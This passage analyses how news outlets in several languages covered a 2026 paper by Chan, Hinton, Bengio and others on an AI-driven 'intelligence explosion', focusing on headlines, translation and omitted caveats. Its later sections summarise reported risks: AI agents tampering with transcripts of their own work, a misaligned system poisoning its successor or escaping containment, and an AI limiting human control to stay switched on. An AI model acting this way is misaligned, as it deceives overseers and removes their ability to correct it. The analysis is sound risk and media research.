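HotNews also added an adjective. Its headline, *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, puts "AI godfathers" and "explosion" in quotation marks, but not *periculoasă* ("dangerous"). If both sites had taken their adjective from the Guardian's headline, they would probably have used the same one. More likely, both editors added one because "intelligence explosion" doesn't sound especially alarming to someone who hasn't seen the term before, as more intelligence is normally a good thing.

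Chan and colleagues don't treat an intelligence explosion as purely bad. In GovAI's summary, they write that one could "dramatically bring forward AI's benefits". They argue that it would be dangerous, while the Romanian headline includes the danger in its description of the event.

The headline also drops "intelligence", which is a greater loss. In Romanian, as in English, "explosion" can mean any rapid growth, such as a population explosion. Someone who reads that AI technology will undergo an explosion could reasonably think of a boom in its use, with more chatbots, data centres and money. Such a boom was already well under way in 2026, so a forecast of one would not have been news.

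The word "intelligence" identifies what is growing. Leaving it out also removes the only hint of the feedback loop, which a boom in the number of users, for example, need not involve. The quotation marks don't help much, because they mark "explosion" as somebody's special term but enclose only half of that term. A reader who searched for "explosion" alone would not easily find Good's idea or the arguments about it.

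An editor may have made the cut only to avoid repeating "intelligence", since the headline already contains "AI".

In the headline the godfathers are "worried that" the technology *va cunoaște*, "will undergo", an explosion. The headline writer could have kept the doubt with *ar putea cunoaște*, "could undergo", which is only one word longer. A worry, unlike a warning, isn't addressed to anyone, and the headline doesn't mention governments, companies or anything that should be done.

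Jucan's first sentence corrects much of this by using the full term, *explozie a inteligenței*, and mentioning that the authors want governments to prepare for one. As in the Greek report, most of the problems are in the part of the article that reaches the most people.

Both sites also ran the story for a general audience. Each has a technology section, but HotNews filed the article under current affairs and Enikos under international news. Readers of those sections are less likely to know the term, so the wording of the headline mattered more than it would have on a technology page.

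### Axios's story in Ukrainian

Vlasti names Axios and links to its article, so readers can compare individual phrases in the two languages. Some phrases became stronger in translation and others weaker.

Nearly all the strengthening is in the headline. In the version for sharing, Axios had written that the window may close "if" AI begins improving itself. The Ukrainian headline uses *коли*, which normally means "when", and replaces the window that may close with "almost no" time left for humanity to react. It ends with a dash and the names OpenAI and Anthropic. In Ukrainian news headlines, what follows such a dash is usually the source of the statement, so the two companies appear to have issued the warning. The authors, however, wrote in a personal capacity, and the article's first sentence attributes the warning to researchers and executives, some of them at those companies.

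The article repeats the line about almost no time and presents it as something the authors stress. The sentence it paraphrases appears directly below, correctly translated, with *може* for "may", so a reader can see that the authors were less certain than the paraphrase suggests.

Elsewhere the Ukrainian writer was more careful than the American one. Olson wrote that, according to the authors, self-improving models "will create" an intelligence explosion. In Vlasti's version such models *можуть спричинити*, "may cause", a very rapid growth in capabilities, which is much closer to the paper's claim. The Ukrainian writer also kept the statement that an intelligence explosion is far from guaranteed, and listed four possible obstacles, from limited computing power to long training cycles.

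But it tends to preserve the errors. The Ukrainian article repeats Olson's definition of recursive self-improvement, including the part about speed, and also narrows the safety requirements to testing powerful systems. Someone working only from Axios could not have noticed either problem.

Vlasti made a mistake that may be new. The paper's first group of recommendations would let governments see how far companies have automated their research. Vlasti reports that the researchers call for *більшої прозорості урядів*, literally "greater transparency of governments", about the automation of AI research. This reverses the proposal by making governments disclose information. The phrase probably comes from English wording about transparency for governments, or about what governments can see. The next sentence mentions mandatory incident reporting and independent evaluators, so a reader might guess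 that the companies are supposed to do the disclosing.

The Ukrainian article also refers to evidence that systems at Anthropic and OpenAI are taking over more of the companies' internal research. This evidence comes from the companies' own accounts of their work. For Anthropic, it is the figures for code and R&D work. For OpenAI, Chan and colleagues cite, in GovAI's summary, the company's September statement that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

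### The two labels in translation

| Language | "Godfather" | "Intelligence explosion" |
|---|---|---|
| Greek | νονός | έκρηξη νοημοσύνης |
| Romanian | naș | explozie a inteligenței |
| Russian | крёстный отец | взрыв интеллекта, интеллектуальный взрыв |
| Hungarian | keresztapa | intelligenciarobbanás |
| German | Pate | Intelligenzexplosion |
| French | parrain | explosion d'intelligence |

The nickname "godfather" is easy to translate. Each of these languages has an everyday word for a sponsor at a baptism, and the same word is the title of Francis Ford Coppola's film, so the mixture of respect and menace survives. Hebrew uses *sandak*, the man who holds the baby at a circumcision, in the same way. Greek newspapers also write about the "godfathers of the night", who run protection rackets. The Greek and Romanian headlines put the nickname in quotation marks, which shows that it is borrowed,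 and both opening sentences correctly refer to "two of" the godfathers, since LeCun didn't sign.

"Intelligence explosion" is harder to translate. Each language has a literal translation, but it explains no more than the English does. It also shares a word with the local term for artificial intelligence, so readers may take it to mean "an explosion of AI", as they could from the HotNews headline. In Russian, *взрыв интеллекта* means "explosion of intellect", but *интеллектуальный взрыв* ("intellectual explosion") could equally describe a sudden burst of ideas among people.

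Vlasti printed the English term in brackets after the Ukrainian one, which lets readers look up the idea. It did the same for recursive self-improvement.

### Hungary, Russia, Israel and Switzerland

Two searches in Hungarian found no report of the paper, but they did find a story that is easy to mistake for one. On 4 November, five weeks after the paper appeared, Szily (2026), in *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót*, wrote for the Hungarian site 444 about Hinton's prediction of a worldwide act of AI sabotage within 14 months. The forecast is Hinton's own and is about sabotage rather than the automation of research.

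Two searches in Russian found no confirmed report either, though Vlasti offers its article in Russian as well as Ukrainian. Mironov (2026) had already called Hinton a godfather of AI on 7 September, three weeks before the paper, in *Крестный отец ИИ предупредил о риске разработки суперинтеллекта для человечества*, which retold a story from The Times for Vesti, the news site of Russia's state broadcaster. Russian has no articles, so the headline could mean either "a godfather of AI" or "the godfather of AI", but Mironov calls Hinton one of several in the text.

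Enikos, Szily and Mironov identify Hinton as a Nobel laureate, while Vlasti mentions the Turing Award. The Nobel Prize is much better known and needs no explanation in a headline. Hinton's prize, in physics, is good evidence that his work on neural networks was important, but much weaker evidence for a forecast about how quickly companies will automate their research.

Two searches in Hebrew and one in English found no Israeli report of the paper. The closest result was an article in the English edition of the daily Israel Hayom, published on 10 September, 18 days before the paper came out. In *Inside the growing fear that AI could wipe out humanity*, Shulman (2026) wrote about a warning from inside an AI company and the debate over regulation that the warning had reopened in Washington.

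No search covered the Swiss press in German or French, so whether Swiss outlets reported the paper remains an open question.

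## Chinese, Korean and Tamil reports

Chinese readers heard about the paper in two rounds. On the morning of 29 September, IT Home retold Bloomberg's report, saying that company executives were worried but giving no figures. A second set of articles followed Hinton's 3 October post on the social network X. These focused on Hinton and gave most prominence to the figure of five weeks. Korean outlets had reported the paper on 29 September, with most prominence given to human extinction.

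### Hinton's post and the articles after it

董 gives the fullest account of the post in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, an article for the financial news site Wallstreetcn. In 董's paraphrase, Hinton wrote that the idea of an intelligence explosion through recursive self-improvement (RSI) had been around for a long time, but that many leading researchers had only recently come to believe it might happen soon. This is a mild remark about what researchers believe, and the paraphrase does not mention the five weeks or any date.

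The post probably prompted the second wave of articles, since 董 cites it and the others came out within two days of it. The first week of October is also China's National Day holiday, when a paper several days old has less news to compete with.

The writers worked for specialist outlets. 梦瑶 (2026) wrote *Hinton发了首篇RSI论文* for QbitAI, a Chinese outlet that covers AI and publishes through the messaging app WeChat. The portal ifeng carried the article on 5 October as a user's upload, with a notice that ifeng only provides storage, so its appearance there doesn't mean that an ifeng editor had checked it. DeepTech, a science and technology publication, supplied *AI一年进展或压缩到五周，辛顿、 Bengio等22位顶尖学者联名警告* (新浪网, 2026), which the portal Sina carried on 4 October.

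### "Hinton's first RSI paper"

梦瑶's headline reads "Hinton has published first RSI paper", and 董's begins with nearly the same phrase. Chinese needs no possessive here, so 梦瑶's headline could mean Hinton's first paper on the subject or the first by anyone, but the article shows that 梦瑶 means Hinton's first.

Either way, the phrase attributes a paper by 22 people to one. Hinton is fifth in the paper's author list. Alan Chan is first and Sören Mindermann last, and only these two have asterisks. 董 and 梦瑶 name neither of them. 梦瑶 goes furthest in crediting Hinton, at one point calling the paper "our Hinton's".

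The paper's title uses "intelligence explosion" rather than "RSI" (recursive self-improvement), but the initials were fashionable by then. Wallstreetcn carried two articles with RSI in the headline on 13 September alone. On 15 September the business and technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网) ran *递归自我改进（RSI）成为AI新热词* (2026), a piece by the technology outlet AppSo. It opens with a joke about the AI world's unmatched talent for coining and packaging terms, and introduces RSI as the successor to AGI, or artificial general intelligence. It also describes a five-level scale of self-improvement on which most current systems are at level two or three.

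An AI enthusiast would therefore have recognised the initials RSI. On a financial site they might confuse some readers, because investors know RSI as the relative strength index, an indicator for trading shares. 董 spells out the term in the article's first sentence.

Huxiu had also asked in its headline whether RSI was an entrance to superintelligence or a "carefully packaged panic business". 董 and 梦瑶 used the buzzword without repeating Huxiu's suspicion.

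### What happened to the conditions

Chan and colleagues' five-week figure depends on three conditions: AI research is fully automated, the returns to research effort stay about where they have been, and no other bottleneck appears. None of the Chinese headlines includes any of these conditions.

| Report | Headline in English | Full automation | Returns hold | No new bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
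| 董, Wallstreetcn | "AI godfather" Hinton's first RSI paper: a year of today's AI progress may take only 5 weeks in future, and humanity's window may already be short | In the summary and mid-article | Mid-article | Not stated as a condition |
| 梦瑶, QbitAI | Hinton has published first RSI paper | Well past the middle | Well past the middle | Well past the middle |
| 新浪网, from DeepTech | A year of AI progress may shrink to five weeks, Hinton, Bengio and others among 22 top scholars jointly warn: "intelligence explosion" is closer than imagined | Past the middle | Past the middle | Past the middle |

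Both headlines that give the figure keep the word "may". 董's headline also specifies a year of *today's* progress, which is what the authors mean.

The summary under 董's headline restores the first condition, full automation, but drops the "may", so that a year's progress "takes only 5 weeks". Wallstreetcn attaches this summary to the link when somebody shares the article, and many people will have seen nothing else. Space was no great obstacle to including the condition in the headline, since 若AI研发全面自动化 ("if AI R&D is fully automated") would have added ten characters to the more than thirty already there.

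In the article itself, 董 first gives the figure in bold type and says it may happen "in extreme cases" once automation passes a critical point. Two of the three conditions appear around the middle. 董 leaves out the third, but the next part of the article describes shortages of computing power and data, so a patient reader could reconstruct the whole claim.

梦瑶 uses the same phrase, "in extreme cases", in a list of the paper's main points near the top. This is the wrong caution, because the authors calculated the five weeks from an average of the historical estimates, not an extreme value. The figure is doubtful because of three assumptions they had to make alongside that average, and the phrase doesn't tell readers what those are. 梦瑶 does state all three clearly, but much later, just before the calculation's result.

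The DeepTech article on 新浪网 has the largest gap between headline and text. The headline begins with the five-week figure and ends by attributing to the 22 scholars the claim that an intelligence explosion is "closer than imagined", but the article quotes none of them saying this. Yet the article also gives the best account of the figure. It calls the calculation a conditional projection, states all three conditions in the sentence before the result, and explains that the year in question is a year at today's speed. It also says near the top that no evidence shows an explosion has begun.

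The Chinese writers included the paper's conditions in their articles, so leaving them out of the headlines was an editorial decision. Journalists in Greece and Romania worked from someone else's summary and could have omitted a qualification because they never saw it.

The last part of 董's headline, that humanity's window "may already be short", also departs from the paper. It starts the countdown now rather than when an explosion begins. 董 ends the article with a correct translation of the paper's sentence about the window.

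### How much of the mechanism they explained

On launch day, Olson defined recursive self-improvement for Axios readers in one sentence. The Chinese articles are several times longer than the Axios article and mostly explain how the loop would work. Their writers had more time and were writing for readers who had chosen a specialist publication.

All three explain that AI research might be easier to automate than chemistry or manufacturing because the work happens on computers, the code runs at once and results come back quickly. 董 and 梦瑶 add that when a company improves its underlying model, every AI researcher running on it improves at the same moment without retraining, which is impossible with a human workforce of any size.

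梦瑶 also explains that expanding a laboratory from a thousand researchers to a million wouldn't make research a thousand times faster, because many of the new researchers would duplicate one another's work or queue for the same equipment. It then gives a useful list of three requirements for automation to lead to an explosion: AI has to work reliably for long periods, this has to raise research output, and the new output has to make AI noticeably better at AI research. Someone who accepts that the first will be met can still doubt the third.

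The reports vary in how well they explain *r*, the returns to research effort. DeepTech's writer explains what happens when *r* is below 1, exactly 1 and above 1. 董 explains only the last case, which is enough to follow the argument. 梦瑶 writes that the loop accelerates when *r* is "high enough" and reports central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, but doesn't mention the threshold of 1, so readers can't tell whether those estimates are high enough.

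None of the three reports mentions that the estimates' margins of error extend below 1. If the true value is below 1, the loop could peter out even with full automation and unlimited computers, so this omission is more serious than any of the missing conditions. DeepTech's writer concludes from the central estimates that diminishing returns have not been strong enough to hold progress back, but the data support that only as a best guess.

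Two of these writers, however, are more careful than the paper about how much of Anthropic's research AI does. 梦瑶 warns readers not to conclude that Claude now does a quarter of the research by itself, and adds that Claude does not yet work fully unsupervised in any category the company measured. DeepTech's writer keeps Anthropic's term, saying that Claude "leads" 26% of the research.

The articles also discuss other companies. DeepTech reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's research department was getting about 3.1 eight-hour days of work from AI agents for every day of human work. 董 cites a Google statement that AI plays a part in almost all of its work on code, technical design and research ideas. Both make automation look industry-wide, but neither is comparable with Anthropic's 26%. Hours of agent work don't measure how much useful research was produced, and AI can "play a part" in a task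 even if it only corrects a typing error.

### An explosion without dangers or remedies

梦瑶 explains the mechanism carefully but writes almost nothing about why anyone should worry. The article doesn't discuss loss of control, biological or cyber attacks, or checks on power, and it includes none of the authors' recommendations. The closest it comes is a remark that the truly dangerous thing about an intelligence explosion is that the source of the acceleration is itself accelerating. It ends by suggesting that AI's most dramatic scaling-up may be in AI research.

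梦瑶's article turns a paper addressed to heads of government into exciting technology news, partly through its tone. It opens with slang, describes RSI as "super super super super hot", and adds "(cries)" after the thought that an explosion has already started and "(laughs)" after the paper's denial. Its statements about the mechanism may all be accurate, but it leaves out what Entman would call the problem and the remedy, so a reader could finish it looking forward to an intelligence explosion.

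董 and DeepTech's writer cover the authors' three groups of dangers and three groups of recommendations. 董 also explains that the authors call for mandatory reporting because existing rules either don't properly cover companies' internal use of AI or don't specify what they should measure. 董 includes the international agreements that Olson and IT Home left out.

The summary at the top of 董's article is much blunter. In it, the authors warn that governments must set up a regulatory framework immediately, before computing power stops being a bottleneck, or humanity "will" face a systemic loss of control. Chan and colleagues are more tentative on both points, and nothing in the body of the article supports the computing deadline.

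### Copies, reposts and "just now"

The articles by 董 and 梦瑶 share too much to be independent readings of the paper. Both call the authors an all-star line-up and contrast copying an AI with the five years a person spends on a doctorate. Both list the same four obstacles in the same order, and both say that no number of AI agents could finish a three-month training run in five minutes.

董 probably based the Wallstreetcn article on QbitAI's text, since it reads like a tidier version with the dangers and remedies added. But the article gives a time, 19:26, and no date, so QbitAI could have borrowed from 董 instead. Either way, one writer chose the phrase "in extreme cases" and the other copied it.

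董 also writes that internal data from leading laboratories show AI's share of research growing geometrically. The article's only data are Anthropic's figures for March and August, and two points are too few to tell geometric growth from a single jump. The summary mentions the rise to 26% without naming Anthropic, as if the figure described the whole industry.

On 5 October, 23 minutes before QbitAI's article appeared on ifeng, the portal NetEase (网易) published *刚刚，Hinton发了首篇RSI论文* (2026), the same headline as QbitAI's with 刚刚, "just now", in front. This was wrong, because GovAI's page for Chan and colleagues gives the publication date as 28 September, a week earlier. Chinese technology outlets use "just now" so routinely that regular readers may discount it, but someone who had seen IT Home's report in September could have thought this was a second paper.

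The headline was still circulating on 21 October, when Sina (新浪网) published *“AI教父”辛顿发了首篇RSI论文！* (2026), with an exclamation mark added. The text had passed from Datawhale, a data science learning community, to an account called Turing AI and then to Sina, with a note offering to delete it if anyone complained about copyright. In its opening, Hinton and Bengio join Andrew Barto "and" 22 top scholars from OpenAI, Microsoft and other leading institutions, which, read literally, makes 25 authors. The wording also suggests that company scientists dominate the list, although OpenAI and Microsoft have only one author each.

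### Extinction in the Korean headlines

Three Korean outlets reported the paper on 29 September, and their headlines grew more alarming as the day went on.

| Report | Korean time | Headline in English |
|---|---|---|
| 정, iNews24 | 08:51 | The age of AI developing AI… scholars: "Intelligence explosion, threat to humanity" |
| Segye Ilbo | 18:49 | "Human extinction if we can't control AI's intelligence explosion" vs "AI won't run amok" |
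| Seoul Shinmun | 22:55 | The age of AI developing AI… "Human extinction in an intelligence explosion" |

정's morning version mentions extinction in the first paragraph, as the worst case. Further down, 정 gives the steps in the right order: an intelligence explosion could make AI hard to control, and if people lose control, the most extreme outcome could be extinction.

The national daily Segye Ilbo put extinction in the headline but kept the intermediate step, failure to control the intelligence explosion. 김 (2026), in *“AI 지능 폭발 통제 못하면 인류 멸망” vs “AI는 폭주 안한다”*, sets the paper's authors against Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia. The headline pairs two similar words, *pokbal* (폭발, "explosion") and *pokju* (폭주, "running out of control"), so Huang seems to deny exactly what the authors assert. But AI research could speed up enormously under perfect human control, and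 AI could escape control without any such speed-up.

The headline in another national daily, Seoul Shinmun's *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대…“지능 폭발 땐 인류 멸망”* (2026), leaves out the middle step and presents extinction as a direct result of the explosion. The claim is in quotation marks, as though the authors had said it. The newspaper's own summary is far milder, giving loss of control as the extreme case and not mentioning extinction.

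Korean headlines often omit verbs, which leaves no natural place for "could", but a noun can also express uncertainty. Seoul Shinmun's keywords for the article include 인류 멸망 우려 ("fear of human extinction"), and including 우려 ("fear") in the headline would have added only two syllables.

The three reports probably share a source. 정 and 김 attribute the paper to the Cambridge programme in an identical clause, with the same date and abbreviation, and the headlines of 정 and Seoul Shinmun have the same first half. A Korean news agency story would explain both overlaps, although the later outlets may have followed iNews24.

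The Chinese reports differ sharply from the Korean ones. 董 and 梦瑶 don't mention extinction, and the most extreme danger DeepTech describes is that people gradually lose effective control of highly autonomous systems. One reason for the difference may be that the Korean papers Segye Ilbo and Seoul Shinmun ran the story as international news, for readers who had no particular interest in research productivity and would need less explanation of extinction than of *r*.

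### "Most" projects in two years, or "some" by mid-2028

According to the forecast in the iNews24 article, complex AI research projects that now take people months could mostly be automated within two years. 정 doesn't use the five-week figure.

정's date is right. Chan and colleagues extrapolate to mid-2028, about 21 months after the article appeared. The article also keeps their condition, "if this trend continues", in the preceding sentence, but omits their description of the forecast as a tentative extrapolation. It says the researchers "saw" that this could happen, which is the ordinary Korean way of reporting an expert's judgement, so the extrapolation reads like a considered prediction.

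DeepTech covers the same forecast and keeps that caution, noting that the authors explicitly call it preliminary. It also says AI might be able to automate *some* months-long projects by mid-2028, where 정 writes *most* (대부분). The difference matters greatly to a company planning its staff or a government planning for unemployment. The trend behind the forecast measures how long a task AI can handle, so it doesn't by itself show what share of projects AI would take over.

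董 and 梦瑶 both omit the forecast that by mid-2028 AI will only be able to handle projects of several months. Without that forecast, readers could misjudge when a year's progress would take five weeks. This tenfold speed-up would come about a year and a half after full automation, which neither writer dates more precisely than "the next few years". Someone skimming either article could count from October 2026 instead and expect the speed-up in the spring of 2028.

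No Chinese or Korean headline used the 2028 date. The five-week figure is shorter, stranger and easier to compare with ordinary life, and because it is a conditional speed, it can't turn out wrong on a particular day. A forecast with a date is more useful to readers because they can check it when the date arrives.

### Resident supervisors

The last three paragraphs of 정's short article are about what governments should do, and the subheading calls for a system of supervision before people lose control. Companies would report how far they had automated their research, and regulators would station staff inside them. AI development could be reduced or suspended at companies that failed to meet safety standards. Governments would also draw up emergency plans for shocks to the labour market and conflict between countries.

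The third of these is closer to the paper than Olson's version, in which the safety requirements were only for testing powerful systems. 정 makes clear that failing to meet a standard could stop the work. Seoul Shinmun also chose the resident supervisors for its summary, along with mandatory reporting of key indicators. The supervisors may have appealed to editors because an official with a desk in the laboratory is easy to picture.

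Like Olson, 정 leaves out the erosion of checks on power. Korean readers learn that AI could escape human control and that regulators should intervene to prevent it, but not that the authors also worry about what a government might do with a lead in AI. This omission makes the case for resident supervisors look simpler.

iNews24 illustrated the article with a picture about slowing down AI development, which it had made with ChatGPT.

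### Tamil

One search of a news collection returned no pages in Tamil. This is only weak evidence that the Tamil press did not report the paper, because no search covered the websites of Tamil outlets in India or Sri Lanka.

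## Which catastrophe scenarios came from the paper and which from other warnings

The extinction in the Korean headlines came from the paper, where Chan and colleagues use the word only once. At the end of a passage about oversight, they write that losing control of AI could lead to catastrophes "including, at the extreme, the marginalization or extinction of humanity". In GovAI's one-page summary, they leave out extinction and go no further than systems that "act to marginalize humanity". Journalists who wrote about extinction had therefore opened the paper, followed somebody who had, or got the idea from one of the many other sources available that autumn.

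The authors cite two earlier publications for that sentence: the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio led, and *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in *Science*. Seven of the *Science* article's 25 authors, including Hinton and Bengio, also signed the 2026 paper. The authors cite the same two publications when they mention biological attacks, cyberattacks and job losses. A news story that only names these dangers therefore leaves out what is new in the paper, which is an argument about what happens to them when AI improves much faster.

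### What speed does to each danger

Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion would make the known risks of AI arrive sooner, leaving people less time to avoid or adapt to them. Countries might avoid a danger, for example, by agreeing not to develop a certain capability.

Biological attacks are their clearest example. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to one person after another. To use invented numbers, suppose an attacker needs ten months to design a virus, while defenders need ten months to design a vaccine and another ten to make and distribute it. If AI makes design ten times as fast, the attacker needs one month and the defenders need eleven, so the attack becomes ten times as fast but the response less than twice as fast. The order of inventions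 could make this worse, for instance if AI models that are good at biology come out before adequate safeguards against misuse.

The paper acknowledges that the argument is much weaker for cyberattacks. Attack and defence are both largely digital, so AI could speed up both and defence might keep pace, although human organisations may still slow the defenders down, according to a note. This is awkward for news coverage because a cyberattack was probably the danger that readers found easiest to believe, after a summer in which AI systems had broken into real companies.

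Job losses get the least attention. The authors list labour market disruption among the risks that would come sooner and want emergency plans for it, but they don't explain how it would unfold. Presumably they mean that people retrain and governments reform benefits at about the same pace however fast AI improves.

The risk of losing control depends more on how much of the research people do than on how fast it goes. As people do less, they have fewer chances to notice problems and gradually lose the expertise to fix them. AI could do the checking, but nobody yet knows how to make AI overseers reliable. A system whose aims differ from its makers' could then "poison" the development of its successor or escape the environment where its makers meant to keep it.

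The paper's evidence for the second possibility is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own work. The paper says more capable systems might keep running outside their operators' computers, in networks that are hard to contain. Extinction comes only after all of this. None of these steps strictly requires an intelligence explosion. A company could hand all its research to AI, find that *r* is below 1, watch progress peter out, and still no longer understand its own systems, though an explosion would leave it less time to notice the problem.

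States could come into conflict before an intelligence explosion begins. If a country expects a rival to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, it has a reason to threaten or attack while the lead is still modest, even if that expectation is wrong.

The erosion of checks on power also starts with a lead in AI. The authors argue that courts, parliaments, rival companies and rival states can restrain one another only while none can vastly out-think and out-execute the rest. People with secret access to the best AI could use it to persuade a few key decision-makers. In the longer run, a government that had automated its main functions would need fewer people's cooperation to seize or consolidate power. This last danger grows as automation spreads, whether quickly or slowly.

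The authors say all these effects are uncertain. AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give everyone more time. Even a generally superhuman AI would have to wait for experiments, supply chains and regulators. Rivals might catch up quickly as the technology spread, and AI could also speed up research on safety.

### What a bare list loses

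Anyone who had followed AI news for a few years had read many warnings about biological attacks, cyberattacks, job losses and loss of control. According to GovAI's summary, Chan and colleagues add that these developments "could arrive much faster than society can adapt". An article that lists these dangers without that claim gives readers no reason to treat the September paper as news.

The claim also determines what would help. Better vaccines are a good answer to a dangerous virus, but if the virus comes before the vaccine factories are ready, somebody has to decide to build them before anyone has seen the virus. This is why the authors insist on preparing in advance, and why their recommendations contain so much about reporting and emergency plans. When only the disasters are listed, those recommendations look like an odd collection of bureaucratic measures.

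Different evidence also supports or weakens each version. A serious AI-assisted cyberattack would confirm the bare list but would be little evidence about whether progress is about to speed up. A new method for making vaccines in a week would weaken the argument about speed without making an attack any less likely.

When a list of threats leaves out the claim about speed, its source is hard to identify, as with the threats that Olson took from Hinton's earlier statements. The wording sometimes helps. "AI-enabled pandemics" and "cyber attacks on critical infrastructure" come from GovAI's summary, while the paper's phrase is "biological and cyber attacks". The summary is more alarming, since most conceivable biological attacks would not cause a pandemic.

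### A terrorism study at Harvard

Three weeks after the paper, an article appeared that is easy to take for late coverage of it. Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, interviewed the computer scientist Stephen Casper for the Harvard Gazette, the university's own news site. The title sounds like the paper's closing window, and the line beneath it warns that companies must act now. (The answer to the question in the title, given in the second paragraph, is no.)

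The interview is about a different study, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026), which Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs published on 15 October. The study examines how terrorists might carry out a first major attack with the help of AI, and which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to it. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out the likely causes while they can still address them.

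Casper told Pazzanese that his team counts an attack as major if terrorists kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage. The team took these thresholds from definitions in certain laws on frontier AI. An attack that hurt nobody would still count if it did enough damage. The thresholds are very low compared with the paper's worst case, but they suit a study of the first major attack, which may not be the worst.

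The study covers biological, chemical and cyber attacks because AI companies and government testing institutes mainly look for those. Casper also expects the attacker to use either a poorly safeguarded closed-weight model, which its developer keeps on its own computers and offers as a service, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Casper and colleagues finish with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions about how the first attack may happen, written so that events can prove them wrong.

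The Belfer study overlaps somewhat with the paper. Chan and colleagues also want better defences against "malicious non-state actors", including medical countermeasures, and they cite work by Casper three times. But the causes are quite different. The Belfer study's scenario requires a terrorist group and a good enough model. It doesn't depend on AI improving AI, and the danger would remain even if AI progress stopped. Juelich (2026), one of the study's co-authors, wrote in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, published on the national security site Lawfare on 2 December, that the jihadist group Boko Haram had already integrated AI into its combat and daily operations.

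The Gazette's introduction makes it easier to confuse catastrophes caused by AI with those caused by people using it, such as terrorists with a chatbot. It opens by asking about a catastrophe "caused by AI running amok", and then describes how agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into hundreds of systems. Casper told Pazzanese that the recent incidents had not prompted the study, though they had made the public and policymakers think harder about AI risks.

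The introduction doesn't mention the Hinton–Bengio paper, though it covers other news from the same weeks: the calls by company chiefs for a slowdown, OpenAI's pause in training, and a passage in Anthropic's share prospectus about an "existential threat to humanity". A brief search found no Gazette article about the paper. The other article on AI risk it found, Pazzanese's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), dates from 5 August, nearly eight weeks before the paper, and concerns the summer's security breaches. The lack of coverage is not very surprising, because a university news site mostly reports on its own university's research, and none of the paper's 22 authors lists Harvard as an employer.

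### "One year perhaps"

Hinton's own warnings are harder to separate from the paper, because he signed it and gave several of them within a few weeks. Greek outlets reported at least three, each under a headline about the "godfather" of AI.

The first warning is the closest to the paper. On 16 September, 12 days before the paper came out, Hinton briefed members of the US Congress behind closed doors. On 22 September, HuffPost Greece (2026) reported in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη – Ο «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* that, according to Hinton, there was "one year perhaps" left to set limits. According to the site's summary of the article, which carries a notice that it was AI-generated and may contain mistakes, Hinton stressed recursive self-improvement and the possibility that it would let AI escape human control. The summary also reports that he proposed a law requiring off switches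 in advanced models, and that Senator Rand Paul objected because of the possible effect on innovation.

The mechanism and the danger are the same as in the paper, but Chan and colleagues set no deadline for governments to act. The only calendar date in their forecast, mid-2028, refers to research projects that take months. They also don't propose off switches inside models. The closest thing in the paper is a set of options for pausing particular jobs in a data centre, which has the advantage of not relying on the model to switch itself off.

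The second article, Koumpouras's *Ο νονός της AI προειδοποιεί* (2026), appeared on the Greek technology site Techmaniacs on 29 September, less than 24 hours after the paper and around the same time as the Greek and Romanian stories about it. Koumpouras reported Hinton's fear that a very advanced system might form intermediate goals of its own, which are goals useful for almost any task, such as staying switched on. Even a well-meaning AI could decide that it had to limit human control to do its job, so Hinton wanted independent bodies to assess the safety of AI systems.

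The article's summary mentions neither the paper nor self-improvement. Hinton's worry there is about an AI's goals, and it would apply even to a single powerful system that never helped to build another. The paper assumes such systems are possible and is about what happens when they do AI research. Some of the article's material may also be older than the article itself, because Techmaniacs cites Yann LeCun for the opposite view and describes him as the head of Meta's research centre, though he left Meta at the end of 2025.

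### Three Mile Island, then Chernobyl

On 4 November several outlets retold an interview that Hinton had given to the Guardian. The fullest Greek version is Newpost's *Ο «νονός» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης προειδοποιεί* (2026). Hinton called the recent break-ins by AI agents a warning shot and compared them to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down. He predicted that the AI equivalent of Chernobyl would follow later in 2026 or in 2027, and said it might finally make people pay attention. His example was a cyberattack using AI that knocked out a country's electricity generation or brought down its financial system.

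The Hungarian article of the same day, which said a worldwide act of AI sabotage would come within 14 months, is very probably based on this prediction, because the end of 2027 was just under 14 months away on 4 November 2026. If so, the headline replaced a loose "this year or next" with a specific deadline and described an attack on one country as a worldwide one.

The blackout scenario resembles the attacks on critical infrastructure in GovAI's summary, but the reasoning behind it is almost the reverse of the paper's. Hinton hopes that a disaster will wake people up, which assumes they will still be able to act afterwards. Casper likewise told Pazzanese that if an attack did happen, he wanted the study to help prevent a second or third. Chan and colleagues worry that the chance to act may be lost once an intelligence explosion has begun. A government could reasonably wait for an accident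 if it based its policy on the Chernobyl comparison, but not if it based its policy on the paper.

Newpost also reports that Hinton doesn't expect AI to become conscious and kill everyone like the villain of a Hollywood film. He is more concerned about mass unemployment, social division and a wider gap between rich and poor. Anyone who mistook the interview for coverage of the paper would think that Hinton had changed his mind about extinction in five weeks. He may only have been rejecting the film version, but the Greek paraphrase is too short to tell. The loss of control described in the paper doesn't involve consciousness, and the paper presents extinction as an extreme possibility that the authors don't say they expect.

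Other parts of the interview don't fit the paper. Hinton said that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman understood the risks and didn't "give a damn", because they would rather have the money. That remark would be unlikely to appear in the paper, which Altman's chief scientist co-wrote. Arseniou (2026), writing for the Greek news site iefimerida, used another line from the interview as the headline, *«Ίσως τελικά η ανθρωπότητα να ήταν καλύτερα χωρίς την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»* (humanity might have been better off without AI). The paper contains no such judgement on the technology as a whole.

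### The warnings by date

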